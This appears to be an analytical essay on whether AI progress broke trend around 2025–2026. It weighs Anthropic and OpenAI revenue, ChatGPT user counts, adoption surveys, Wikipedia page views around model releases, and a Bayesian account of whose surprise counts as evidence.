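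Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth rate was almost the same in the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, but revenue rose by eight times as many dollars in the later quarter. The rate was unusual in the first half of 2026, when it nearly tripled and stayed at that level for two quarters. A mixture of products that each grow at a steady rate can't explain this pattern, because the mixture's growth rate can only rise, and Anthropic's fell throughout 2025. If revenue had kept growing 48% a quarter, it would have reached about $6.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but actual revenue was about 2.6 times that.

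### ChatGPT's weekly users

OpenAI announces ChatGPT's weekly user count when it passes a round number. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (IT之家, 2026), from a Chinese technology site, lists these announcements since the first in November 2023. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) adds a figure for late July 2026.

| Period | Weekly users | Growth at an annual rate |
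|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 million to 200 million | 2.5 times |
| August 2024 to March 2025 | 200 million to 500 million | 4.8 times |
| March to July 2025 | 500 million to 700 million | 2.7 times |
| July 2025 to February 2026 | 700 million to 900 million | 1.5 times |
| February to July 2026 | 900 million to almost 1 billion | 1.3 times |
| July to September 2026 | almost 1 billion to 1.2 billion | 3 times |

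ChatGPT's growth was slowing in the winter when programmers took up coding agents. Few people use ChatGPT to write software, so the slowdown isn't evidence against a threshold in coding. A large change in one kind of work may not show up in total user numbers.

The speed-up in the summer of 2026 is harder to interpret. An OpenAI product lead said that ChatGPT had gained about 100 million weekly users in each of the previous two 30-day periods, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about halfway through those 60 days, so the new model can't explain the first half of the gain. Students returning to school may explain some of the gain. If that pace had continued, ChatGPT would have had about 1.4 billion weekly users by early December. On 2 December OpenAI put the number at more than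 1.2 billion, so the faster growth seems to have ended by the autumn.

OpenAI has also changed the unit it reports. It announced a billion monthly users in June 2026, as Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) points out, and later went back to weekly figures. Every weekly user is also a monthly user, so a billion weekly users is a stronger claim than a billion monthly users. The two are easy to confuse. Willison gives ChatGPT 800 million monthly users in November 2025, but OpenAI had announced that number as a weekly count.

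Paying for a product is better evidence that it is useful than visiting it. In February 2026 OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users, and by December it had a combined total of over 100 million. Paying users grew by about 70% in that time, while weekly users grew by a third. But OpenAI also added new features to its paid plans in those months, so better models may not be the reason for the growth in paying users.

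### What people do with it

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reports that consumer accounts sent about 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a year later. Daily messages grew 5.8-fold while weekly users grew about 3.5-fold, so the average user sent roughly two-thirds more messages.

The study also followed groups of people who had signed up at about the same time. The earliest users sent slightly fewer messages over 2023 and 2024, then began sending more in late 2024, and by mid-2025 they were using ChatGPT more than ever. Usage within a group is closer to a test of usefulness than total usage, because new users can't affect it. Chatterji and colleagues suggest two reasons for the rise, of which only the first is a threshold in the tool: the models improved, and people slowly found new uses for what the models could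 already do.

About 4% of the messages were about programming, and the share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. The study leaves out business accounts and the API, where companies do much of their coding with AI.

### Surveys of workers and firms

Repeated household surveys by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who also co-wrote the ChatGPT study, found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI rose from about 45% in August 2024 to 55% in August 2025. The share who used it for work rose less, from about 33% to 37%. The estimated share of all working hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. This measure captures heavier use by the same people, which a yes-or-no question misses. All these figures depend on people's memory and on whether they recognise that a product contains AI.

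The US Census Bureau surveys firms instead of people, and its numbers are much lower. Until late 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from about 4% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. The Bureau then asked about use in any business function, which also covers work such as marketing and bookkeeping, and the share jumped to about 18%. The change in the question caused the jump, but on a chart that joined the two series it would look like a threshold crossed just as coding agents improved.

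On the new question, the share rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. Log-odds are the best way to compare growth in a share, because a share can't exceed 100%. They rose by 0.25 in those eight months, or about 0.4 a year, compared with about 0.5 a year under the old question. These figures show no sign that firms adopted AI faster after November. At the recent rate, the share would take about 12 years to go from 10% to 90%.

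Each firm counts once in this survey, whether it is a bakery that drafts an advertisement with ChatGPT or a software company where agents write most of the code. By the third quarter of 2026, more than 11,900 customers were paying Anthropic $100,000 or more a year. Even if all of them were American, they would make up about 0.2% of the roughly six million US firms with employees, and most of them were probably using AI already. Anthropic's revenue could therefore multiply without changing the survey's adoption rate. A threshold in coding would be easier to see in the Bureau's figures for software and other information businesses.

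### Anthropic's run rate

A run rate turns recent sales into a yearly figure. Ehsan gives Anthropic's method, from its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC):

run rate = 13 × (usage fees over the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

The run rate reacts faster than booked revenue and is higher when sales are growing. At the end of October it was $81 billion, while the third quarter's booked revenue comes to about $68 billion a year. According to the filing, the run rate isn't a forecast, no outsider has verified it, and it can swing with holidays.

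| Date | Run rate | Who gave the figure | Growth since the row above, at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | nearly $1 billion | unnamed sources | |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Anthropic | about 9 times |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | Anthropic | about 40 times |
| 6 April 2026 | over $30 billion | Anthropic | about 190 times |
| Mid-May 2026 | over $47 billion | Anthropic | about 70 times |
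| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | an unnamed source | about 5 times |
| End of September 2026 | about $71 billion | Ehsan's calculation | under 2 times |
| End of October 2026 | about $81 billion | Anthropic, in its SEC filing | about 5 times |

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI?* (2025) gives the first figure. Willison (2026) collected Anthropic's spring statements. The July figure comes from a Reuters report published in Cyprus Mail as *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

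Annual rates exaggerate small errors when the periods are this short, and growth of 190 times a year means only that sales doubled about every seven weeks. The dates are also imprecise. Anthropic said in late May that it had passed $47 billion earlier that month. Measured from the end of 2025, that is growth of nearly 90 times a year if it reached that level in the middle of May, and a little over 50 times if it did so at the end. Growth clearly slowed later, to between 5 and 7 times a year, whichever date is used.

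The bend is therefore real, and it came one to two months after programmers said the tools had improved. It was also larger for the tool that had improved. Anthropic said in February that Claude Code's run rate had more than doubled since the start of the year, to over $2.5 billion. Its other revenue rose by a little under half in the same six weeks. Some of that will also have come from coding, since other companies build coding products on Claude.

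Anthropic's revenue grew much faster in 2026 than the company had expected. Understanding AI's *It still doesn't look like there's an AI bubble* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2025 Anthropic expected to earn a little over $15 billion in 2026. The company earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of that year.

Rival companies' run rates aren't very useful for comparison because the companies count sales differently. Anthropic includes sales that cloud companies such as Amazon make on its behalf, and OpenAI doesn't, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*. OpenAI's run rate was reportedly $40 billion in August 2026. In late September the press reported about $70 billion, but that included partners' sales, and OpenAI's own figure was $50 billion, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). The $70 billion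 figure implies growth of more than 50 times a year, as fast as Anthropic grew in the spring, while the $50 billion figure implies about five times a year. Even the lower rate is doubtful if the August figure also included some partner sales.

### What could have caused the bulge

Anthropic itself has told investors that price explains its growth. *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the company answers fears of a price war by pointing out that quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% to 132% after it cut the price of Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The same amount of Opus use then cost a third as much. If all of Anthropic's revenue had come from Opus, customers would have had to use seven times as much of it to produce the 132% growth.

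But the price cut and a better model came on the same day, so their effects can't be separated. The cut probably doesn't explain the whole bulge, since growth was even faster in the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic had kept the price the same for the next Opus model.

Heavier use by existing customers clearly contributes to revenue growth. Usage fees accounted for $24.2 billion of the increase in Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions for $6.5 billion, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Five customers accounted for about a quarter of total revenue, or over $8 billion, which is more than three times what all of Anthropic's customers together had paid in the same months of 2025. The decisions of a few technology companies can therefore change the overall revenue trend. Hindustan Times describes a "short-lived craze"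 among companies for using as much AI as possible, after which many of them limited their engineers' spending.

A company can gain large customers by attracting new ones or because existing ones spend more. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 grew 12.5-fold in a year, from about 950 to 11,900, almost exactly as fast as revenue. A customer who went from paying $9,000 to twelve times as much would have crossed the $100,000 line, so the count could have risen this much without any new customers.

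At the start of 2026, Claude Code's weekly users doubled in six weeks while its revenue run rate slightly more than doubled, so revenue per user hardly changed. Revenue growth early in the surge therefore came mostly from more people using the tool. Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would show whether this was still true in April and May, when growth was fastest.

A shortage of computing capacity could also distort the curve. Anthropic had introduced weekly limits on Claude Code in August 2025, so some customers may already have wanted more than it could supply. If so, new chips would let them buy more, and revenue would jump without any improvement in the tool. This might explain part of the spring surge, and Anthropic said in April that it was buying more capacity to meet demand. A shortage is a less convincing explanation for the summer slowdown, because in September the company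 released a model that did the same tasks for 40% less, and a seller that can't meet demand has little reason to make its product cheaper.

The slowdown has several other possible causes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz blames weaker models, since people disliked several of the Opus releases after Opus 4.6, and also mentions a seasonal lull. Customers also had a better alternative in OpenAI's Codex, whose daily use rose tenfold from early August. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation. Growth picked up again in October, which suggests that saturation wasn't the main reason.

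A usefulness threshold in coding best explains the order of events and where growth began. The price cut and a few very large customers probably made the growth much larger than the threshold alone would have.

### Revenue as a smooth function of capability

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has found that AI revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the index rises from C₁ to C₂, revenue should rise from R₁ to R₂:

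R₂ / R₁ = 10^((C₂ − C₁)/15)

With the index rising 14 points a year, revenue would grow about 8.6-fold a year, close to Anthropic's ninefold growth in 2025. If this relation held closely, a forecaster could predict revenue from the index, and the bulge would need no special explanation.

A good fit over several years isn't strong evidence for that, because any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will fit a formula like this one. A stricter test is whether companies whose models improve at similar rates also grow at similar rates. Anthropic's best model scored 150.0 points in November 2025 (Opus 4.5) and 162.5 the following June (Fable 5). The formula predicts that this gain would multiply revenue by 6.8, and Anthropic's run rate grew by a factor of 7.2 between the end of December and the end of July.

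It does worse for OpenAI, whose models gained 11.7 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. That gain should have raised revenue sixfold, but OpenAI's revenue went from about $13 billion in all of 2025 to about $10 billion a quarter by late 2026, roughly three times its 2025 quarterly average.

The formula gets the timing wrong even for Anthropic. Opus 4.6 scored five points more than Opus 4.5, which predicts revenue growth by a factor of 2.2, but the run rate grew by a factor of 3.3 in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.6 times what its earlier growth would have produced, which the formula equates to about six index points, or five months of progress. The formula is too imprecise to detect an excess of this size. An error of three points in a model's score, which is within Epoch's 90% intervals for several models,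 changes the predicted revenue by a factor of 1.6.

Even if total revenue fit a smooth curve perfectly, thresholds could still exist, because it can rise smoothly, like an average benchmark score, while individual customers start buying suddenly.

### How delay blurs the figures

People rarely start using a tool on the day it becomes useful to them. They have to hear about it, try it and perhaps get their employer's approval. Suppose a tool becomes worthwhile for a group of people at one moment, and in each period the same fraction of those who haven't yet adopted it do so. If the average delay is T, the share of the group that has adopted after a time t is:

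share = 1 − e^(−t/T)

With an average delay of one month, 63% of the group has adopted after a month, and the threshold is easy to see. With an average delay of two years, 4% has adopted after a month and 28% after eight months, which looks like a gradual trend.

The Census figures are therefore equally compatible with a large threshold and with a slow spread of older uses and no threshold. Suppose that in November 2025 better agents suddenly made AI worthwhile for another 15% of American firms, which then took two years on average to adopt it. About 4% of all firms would have done so by July 2026, which would account for the entire rise in the survey.

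When adoption takes several steps, it grows fastest some time after the threshold. If firms take six months on average to notice a tool and another six to approve it, adoption grows fastest six months after the tool becomes useful. A forecaster who dated the threshold by the steepest part of the curve would place it half a year too late, and might credit the change to a model released in the meantime.

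The delay between a gain in capability and its adoption should be shortest for a programmer who pays by usage and longest for a large firm that needs legal approval and a budget. Usage fees are therefore a better place to look for a recent threshold than subscriptions or surveys. But a few customers with large bills can move usage fees for unrelated reasons. The Census survey is slower, but their spending doesn't affect it. Anthropic and OpenAI could show whether a rise in usage fees came from a threshold or from a few large customers by publishing how much customers who signed up in the same month spend over the following year, and whether they still use the product at the end of it.

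## Public attention around AI releases since 2022

Adoption surveys and revenue can take months to reflect a better tool, but public attention can shift within days. People who don't follow AI closely learn about its progress mainly from a few bursts of news. Most of those bursts didn't coincide with breaks in the capability trend, so they are a poor guide to when AI progress sped up.

### How researchers measure attention

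Google Trends shows how the popularity of a search term changes over time. Google takes a sample of searches, works out the term's share of all searches in each period, and rescales the shares so that the highest is 100:

value = 100 × (share in this period) / (highest share in any period shown)

The search figures are relative. A peak of 100 shrinks to 50 if the term's share of searches later doubles, and two terms looked up separately both peak at 100 even if one is a thousand times more popular. Words with more than one meaning can also distort the figures. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) charted terms from AI research and found that unrelated searches had contaminated the series for "Attention", the name of a component of language models. Claude, Gemini and o1 have the same problem because they are also the names of a person,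 a star sign and an American visa.

Peaks are also easy to explain afterwards. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) found 40 peaks in Google searches about nine topics, such as abortion, and 48 peaks in news coverage. The paper then gave ChatGPT and Gemini the dates and asked for a prominent event that could explain each peak. It took the answers as confirmation that its method detected real events. But something newsworthy about abortion happens in almost any month, so the paper should also have asked about months without a peak.

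Wikipedia publishes how many times people open each article each day. The researchers behind *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) preferred these counts to Google Trends because they are absolute and anyone can look them up again. They measured an event's total views over a year and its views on the busiest day, and derived a duration from the two:

duration in days = total views / views on the busiest day

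In 2025, the Wikipedia article on Charlie Kirk, an American activist, had 46.5 million views. About 15 million came on a single day after his murder, so the duration (the year's views divided by the busiest day's) was about three days. ChatGPT's article had a similar total in 2023, over 52 million (Igordebraga, AndrewPeterT and colleagues, *The most viewed articles of 2025*, 2026), but its views were spread more evenly. *ChatGPT was Wikipedia's most viewed article of 2023* (Axios, 2023) reports 100,000 to 400,000 views on nearly every day of the first half of that year. If the busiest day had about 400,000, the duration was about 130 days.

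Page views have faults too. Counts for English articles miss events that get a lot of attention in other languages, and readers may split their views among several articles, such as those on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and OpenAI. Some views also don't come from interested readers. Pew Research Center (2026) left the article on Cleopatra out of its rankings because Google's voice assistant used her as an example query, which inflated the count. It also dropped pages with less than 5% or more than 95% of their views from phones, a sign of automated traffic. Wikipedia is losing readers, partly to AI. Pew cites a Wikimedia Foundation estimate from October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, so the same interest now produces fewer views.

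News databases such as GDELT and Media Cloud count articles that match a phrase. They measure what editors choose to publish, and an agency story that fifty sites reprint may count fifty times. Coverage also rises and falls at different times from public interest. *Collective response to the media coverage of COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) found that Wikipedia views and Reddit comments peaked before news coverage did, then dropped sharply while coverage and infections stayed high.

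Surveys can measure how many people have heard of something, which the other measures can't. In March 2023, 58% of American adults told Pew that they had heard of ChatGPT. But surveys are too infrequent to catch a spike that lasts a week. App-store charts update daily but rank apps mainly by recent downloads, so a new app can overtake one that most people already have. Share prices react within minutes, but they reflect what investors expect companies to earn, so they can fall because of news that the public hardly notices.

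### How attention to ChatGPT rose and fell

More than a million people used ChatGPT in its first five days, but its article didn't reach Wikipedia's weekly top ten in any of the four weeks from 27 November to 24 December 2022. *Football, football, football! Wikipedia Football Club!* (Igordebraga, ElijahPepe and colleagues, 2023) lists the most-read articles for those weeks in The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors. The football World Cup was on, and an article needed between 1.2 and 1.5 million views in a week to reach tenth place.

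ChatGPT's Wikipedia article had 1.6 million views in the week of 22 January 2023 (Igordebraga, Max BuddyRoo and SSSB, 2023, *Films, deaths and ChatGPT*). It first topped the chart in the week of 19 March, with 1.8 million views. The following week it had 2.1 million (Igordebraga, TheJoebro64 and colleagues, 2023, *Long live machine, the future supreme*), and in the last full week of April it had 2.15 million (Igordebraga, TheJoeBro64 and colleagues, 2023, *Coronation, chatbot, celebs*).

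Readers' interest in ChatGPT was still growing four months after its launch, whereas attention to a sudden event usually rises and fades faster. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016) followed Wikipedia articles about aircraft crashes. In 73% of cases, the initial rise in views took less than five days from the creation of the article. Views then decayed exponentially, at a rate that didn't depend on the number of deaths. We would expect interest in ChatGPT to keep growing if readers were hearing about it from one another or if new products kept reviving the subject, and both were happening. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, a week later.

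News coverage of AI also grew quickly after ChatGPT's launch. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) counted an average of 132 online news articles a month about AI in the six months before the launch and 842 afterwards. Some outlets had hardly covered the subject before, and only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample dated from before the launch. The study links much of the new interest directly to ChatGPT, but suggests that the launch also made the press more interested in AI generally. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) also found a sharp rise in headlines from December to March, but its count began only a week before the launch, so it can't show how unusual the rise was.

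Part of this coverage may reflect journalists' own excitement. *Journalists, Emotions, and the Introduction of Generative AI Chatbots* (2024) compared journalists' tweets before and after the launch and found that they became more positive, even after adjusting for how often Americans searched for ChatGPT. This suggests that journalists weren't only passing on the public mood. The researchers note that the Christmas holidays could also explain the change.

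Interest in ChatGPT eventually faded while its use kept growing. Fortune (2023) reported that Similarweb's estimate of ChatGPT's unique visitors fell by 5.7% in June 2023. But the number of weekly users doubled between November 2023 and August 2024. Views of ChatGPT's Wikipedia article fell by almost two-thirds in 2024, to just under 19 million. An encyclopedia article is most useful to people who don't yet know what its subject is, so views normally fall once nearly everyone knows.

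That makes the recovery to 43 million views in 2025 puzzling. Igordebraga and colleagues suspect that many people typed "ChatGPT" into a browser and clicked on the encyclopedia article by mistake. Consistent with this, the article's busiest day of the year was 4 June, when ChatGPT had an outage. By then the view count probably reflected use of ChatGPT more than curiosity about it.

### Seven releases compared

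The table compares seven well-known releases with Epoch's trend line and with weekly views on English Wikipedia. It uses views of the DeepSeek article for DeepSeek-R1 and of the ChatGPT article for OpenAI's releases. The Signpost's yearly reviews give totals rather than weekly peaks, so three rows show the average week of that year, which understates any spike.

| Release | ECI score | Epoch's line at that date | Weekly Wikipedia views |
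|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | none | none | 2.15 million (late April 2023) |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 | 123.0 | 2.10 million (two weeks after release) |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 135.8 | 137.3 | about 0.36 million (average for 2024) |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.3 | 2.54 million (the week after release) |
| GPT-4o images, March 2025 | not covered | 144.8 | about 0.83 million (average for 2025) |
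| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | about 0.83 million (average for 2025) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | none | 159.5 | no comparable count |

OpenAI's o1-preview coincided with the clearest break in the trend but seems to have had the smallest audience. It scored almost six points above the previous record, about a year of progress at the old rate, and o1-mini, released the same day, scored slightly higher. But OpenAI offered o1-preview only to paying customers, who could at first send it 30 messages a week. It was mainly better at mathematics, science and programming problems that most people never ask a chatbot, and on ordinary requests the main difference was that it was slower.

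GPT-4 is the release most likely to have combined an unusually large gain in capability with a surge of public attention. It scored about 13 points more than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the closest model on the index to the one behind the original ChatGPT. But the index has no scores for models from before 2023, so it can't show whether GPT-4 was above the earlier trend. The weeks when readership rose also included Bard's launch and a bug that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, so GPT-4 may not explain all of the increase.

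Seven releases that people still remember are too few, and too carefully chosen, to give a meaningful correlation. A less selective comparison starts from the 23 models that Epoch AI lists as record-setters. DeepSeek-R1 isn't on the list, although it drew more readers to Wikipedia in one week than ChatGPT did in any of the weeks above. The list includes the September 2024 update of Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-pro, both of which drew little notice outside the industry.

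### Why DeepSeek-R1 caused a panic

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. R1 scored three points lower than o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released a month earlier, and was about two months behind the frontier on Epoch's line. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, fell by about 17%. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then.

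R1's low cost shook investors. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for it, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run of its previous model, V3, cost less than $6 million in computing time. If good models needed far fewer chips, Nvidia might sell fewer. The capability index doesn't measure cost, so the panic could have been a reasonable reaction to real news even though R1 set no record on the index.

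The timing suggests that attention mattered as well. DeepSeek published the figure for V3 in December, and R1 had been available for a week, including a weekend, before the shares fell. The model changed little between 20 and 27 January, but the number of people talking about it grew. *A wild drive* (Igordebraga, Vestrian24Bio and colleagues, 2025) doesn't list DeepSeek among Wikipedia's ten most-read articles in the week of the release, but the next week it was first. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the next day, which is hard to explain if the first fall reflected a careful estimate of future chip sales.

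The peak in daily visits to DeepSeek's website was short. Visits rose from 8.2 million on 25 January to 49 million on 28 January, then fell to 29.2 million by 31 January, according to Similarweb figures reported in TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long*. At that rate they would halve every four days, though three days are too few to establish a lasting rate. American visits fell faster, from 4.9 million to 2.4 million in the same three days, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Surpasses Google's Gemini in User Traffic, Research Shows* (2025). Even after the fall, DeepSeek had more American visitors than Google's Gemini.

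Rivalry between the United States and China drew more attention to the story. Donald Trump had taken office on the day of the release, and the next day he stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as they announced up to $500 billion of spending on AI infrastructure. A cheap Chinese competitor then seemed to show that this spending was unnecessary, and Trump called it a wake-up call. *Scrums down engagements up*, a blog post from the advertising company Ozone, reports that readership of AI stories on the company's network of publishers quadrupled that week. It also reports a 43% rise for stories about personal investing, so some of the new readers were probably worried about their savings.

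Free access is another possible explanation, and it also involves capability. Most ChatGPT users still had GPT-4o, which scored about 129. R1 was free, scored ten points higher, and showed its reasoning as it worked. The frontier had passed that level two months earlier, but many people first used a reasoning model that week. Free access can't be the full explanation, because Google already offered a free reasoning model on its site for developers, though that model scored only 136 and had no stock-market crash to draw attention to it.

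### Pictures that anyone could judge

OpenAI added a new image generator to GPT-4o on 25 March 2025. Within days, social media was full of family photographs redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Sam Altman wrote on 31 March that ChatGPT had gained a million users in the past hour, while gaining a million in 2022 had taken five days. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that 130 million people had made over 700 million images in the first week. These are the company's own figures, and they include both new and existing users.

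ChatGPT had been able to produce pictures since 2023, and Google had let developers try a similar built-in generator two weeks earlier. OpenAI's version followed instructions more closely and kept people recognisable, which mattered for pictures of the user's own family. These improvements crossed a usefulness threshold of sorts, but the pictures also spread because people could judge them at a glance and wanted to show them to friends. Neither reason applies to a correct proof or a repaired program. A better image generator doesn't raise a model's ECI score.

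### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored within a tenth of a point of Epoch's line. The press treated it as a failure. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport called it "just fine", better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. In *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, Wilkins wrote that it had landed "with a wet thud" and that progress was slowing to a crawl.

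Newport explains that many people had hoped GPT-5 would be a leap like GPT-3 and GPT-4. On the index it was, scoring 24 points more than GPT-4, which had scored 13 points more than GPT-3.5 Turbo. But OpenAI had already released most of that improvement under other names. GPT-5 scored only three points more than o3, which had come out in April, so people who had used o3 noticed a small step. If OpenAI had kept its reasoning models private until August, GPT-5 would probably have amazed people.

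People who had never used a reasoning model should have noticed a larger gain. Yet within days, more than 4,000 ChatGPT users signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. Many of them liked GPT-4o's warmer manner, which no test in the index measures. The score of 150 is for the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length, but ChatGPT sent most everyday questions to a faster, weaker one. Both groups could therefore be disappointed even though GPT-5 was exactly on trend.

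### Mythos Preview and the developer's warning

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Most people who were alarmed by the model could not try it and relied on reports from Anthropic and a few testers, whereas users of ChatGPT or R1 could form their own opinion in minutes.

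*Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat model announcements as advertising for customers and investors. It criticises the commentator Rob Wiblin for repeating Anthropic's claims about Mythos with almost no analysis of his own. The warning is reasonable, since claims that a model is dangerous also make it look impressive. But the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently and found that it could complete a simulated network attack that Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to complete.

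A second alarm followed in May, when METR added Mythos to its time-horizon chart at 16 hours or more. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph, because METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart showed only a 50% success rate, and that the same tasks left plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95%. He added that the tasks are all in software, and that tools such as code interpreters probably account for much of the recent improvement. Relying on a graph by Ramez Naam, he also said that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, but Epoch AI's own table has no score for the model.

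METR's trend gives Marcus some support. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and if the horizon doubles every four months, the best model should have reached about 17 hours by early April. A result of "at least 16" is therefore unsurprising, but the test can't measure much above 16 hours, so it couldn't have detected a much larger jump. Marcus also guessed that Mythos would complete fewer than 20% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps fewer than 10%. Claude Fable 5, which came out two months after Mythos Preview, completed 15.8%.

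Both sides of this argument can be right. A model can be close to the trend on an average of many benchmarks and still be the first to complete a long attack, because every step of the attack must succeed. Companies with networks to protect had good reason to pay attention in April even if the frontier was rising at its usual speed.

### Lasting concern in opinion polls

Unlike these spikes in attention, concern about AI rose and stayed high. Pew regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. By August 2023 it was 52%, and it has hardly moved since.

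| Year | Views of ChatGPT's Wikipedia article | Rise in the ECI frontier | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | over 52 million | none after GPT-4 in March | 52% (August) |
| 2024 | just under 19 million | 16.5 points | 51% (August) |
| 2025 | 43 million | 12.4 points | 50% (June) |

People read about ChatGPT more in 2023 than in either of the next two years, although no model beat GPT-4 on the index between March and December. In 2024 the frontier made its largest gain of the three years, but readership fell sharply. Concern stayed level in both years. Three years of readership data for one article are too little to measure how strongly attention and progress are related, but they fit poorly with the idea that public interest rises when AI progress speeds up.

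The jump in concern came during the eight months when ChatGPT was constantly in the news. In that time, more than 30,000 people, including prominent researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful models, and the heads of the main AI companies signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to that of pandemics and nuclear war. Pew's polls are too far apart to show whether the news coverage, these warnings or people's own experience of chatbots changed their minds. Concern stayed above its 2022 level even after people stopped looking up ChatGPT.

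The share of Americans who say they have heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025. In the June 2025 poll, taken five months after DeepSeek's release and less than three months after the Ghibli pictures, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI was one point lower than in the previous summer. If either episode changed how worried Americans were, the effect had gone by June. The question doesn't measure how strongly people feel, because someone who is slightly uneasy about chatbots in schools gives the same answer as someone who expects a catastrophe.

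## Whose surprise is evidence of a broken trend

Investors panicked over DeepSeek-R1 and programmers marvelled at coding agents while the capability index was rising at about its usual rate. Surprise can still be evidence that a trend has broken, but its strength depends on who is surprised, and mostly on how often that person would have been surprised even if the trend had held.

### Weighing a surprise

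The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a person's surprise is if the trend broke than if it didn't. Bayes' rule says how far the surprise should move an estimate:

odds of a break afterwards = odds beforehand × P(surprise if the trend broke) / P(surprise if it did not)

Suppose there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a new model has broken the trend. If the public would be amazed 90% of the time after a break and 80% of the time without one, their amazement multiplies the odds by 1.125 and raises the chance of a break from 10% to 11%. Now suppose instead that the result falls outside the range a forecaster wrote down in advance. If that happens 60% of the time after a break and 5% of the time without one, it multiplies the odds by 12 and raises the chance from 10% to 57%. These numbers are illustrative.

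In this example the forecaster is less likely than the public to be surprised by a real break, but her surprise is stronger evidence of one because she is rarely surprised when nothing unusual has happened. If she isn't surprised, the chance of a break falls to about 4%.

Counting surprised people doesn't help much, because people who read the same headlines and see the same screenshots are not surprised independently. A million of them may be little more evidence of a break than one. If ten members of the public were surprised independently, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 3.2 and the chance of a break would rise to 27%.

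Usefulness thresholds weaken the evidence further, because crossing one can surprise people even when progress is steady. The more common these thresholds are, the more likely surprise is without a break in the trend, and the closer the ratio gets to 1.

### Six groups compared

The table applies the formula to six groups, again starting from 10%. All the probabilities are guesses, and the order of the groups matters more than the exact figures.

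| Who is surprised | Chance of surprise if the trend broke | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a break afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 11% |
| Users who had given up on an earlier version | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Professionals in the affected field | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 15% |
| AI researchers with no recorded forecast | 0.7 | 0.35 | 2 | 18% |
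| Laboratory staff, about their own model's scores | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 25% |
| Forecasters with recorded probabilities and a good record | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 57% |

Most members of the public had made no forecast of AI progress, so their surprise at a new model mainly shows that they have just heard about it. This is why spikes in public attention were a poor guide to changes in the trend.

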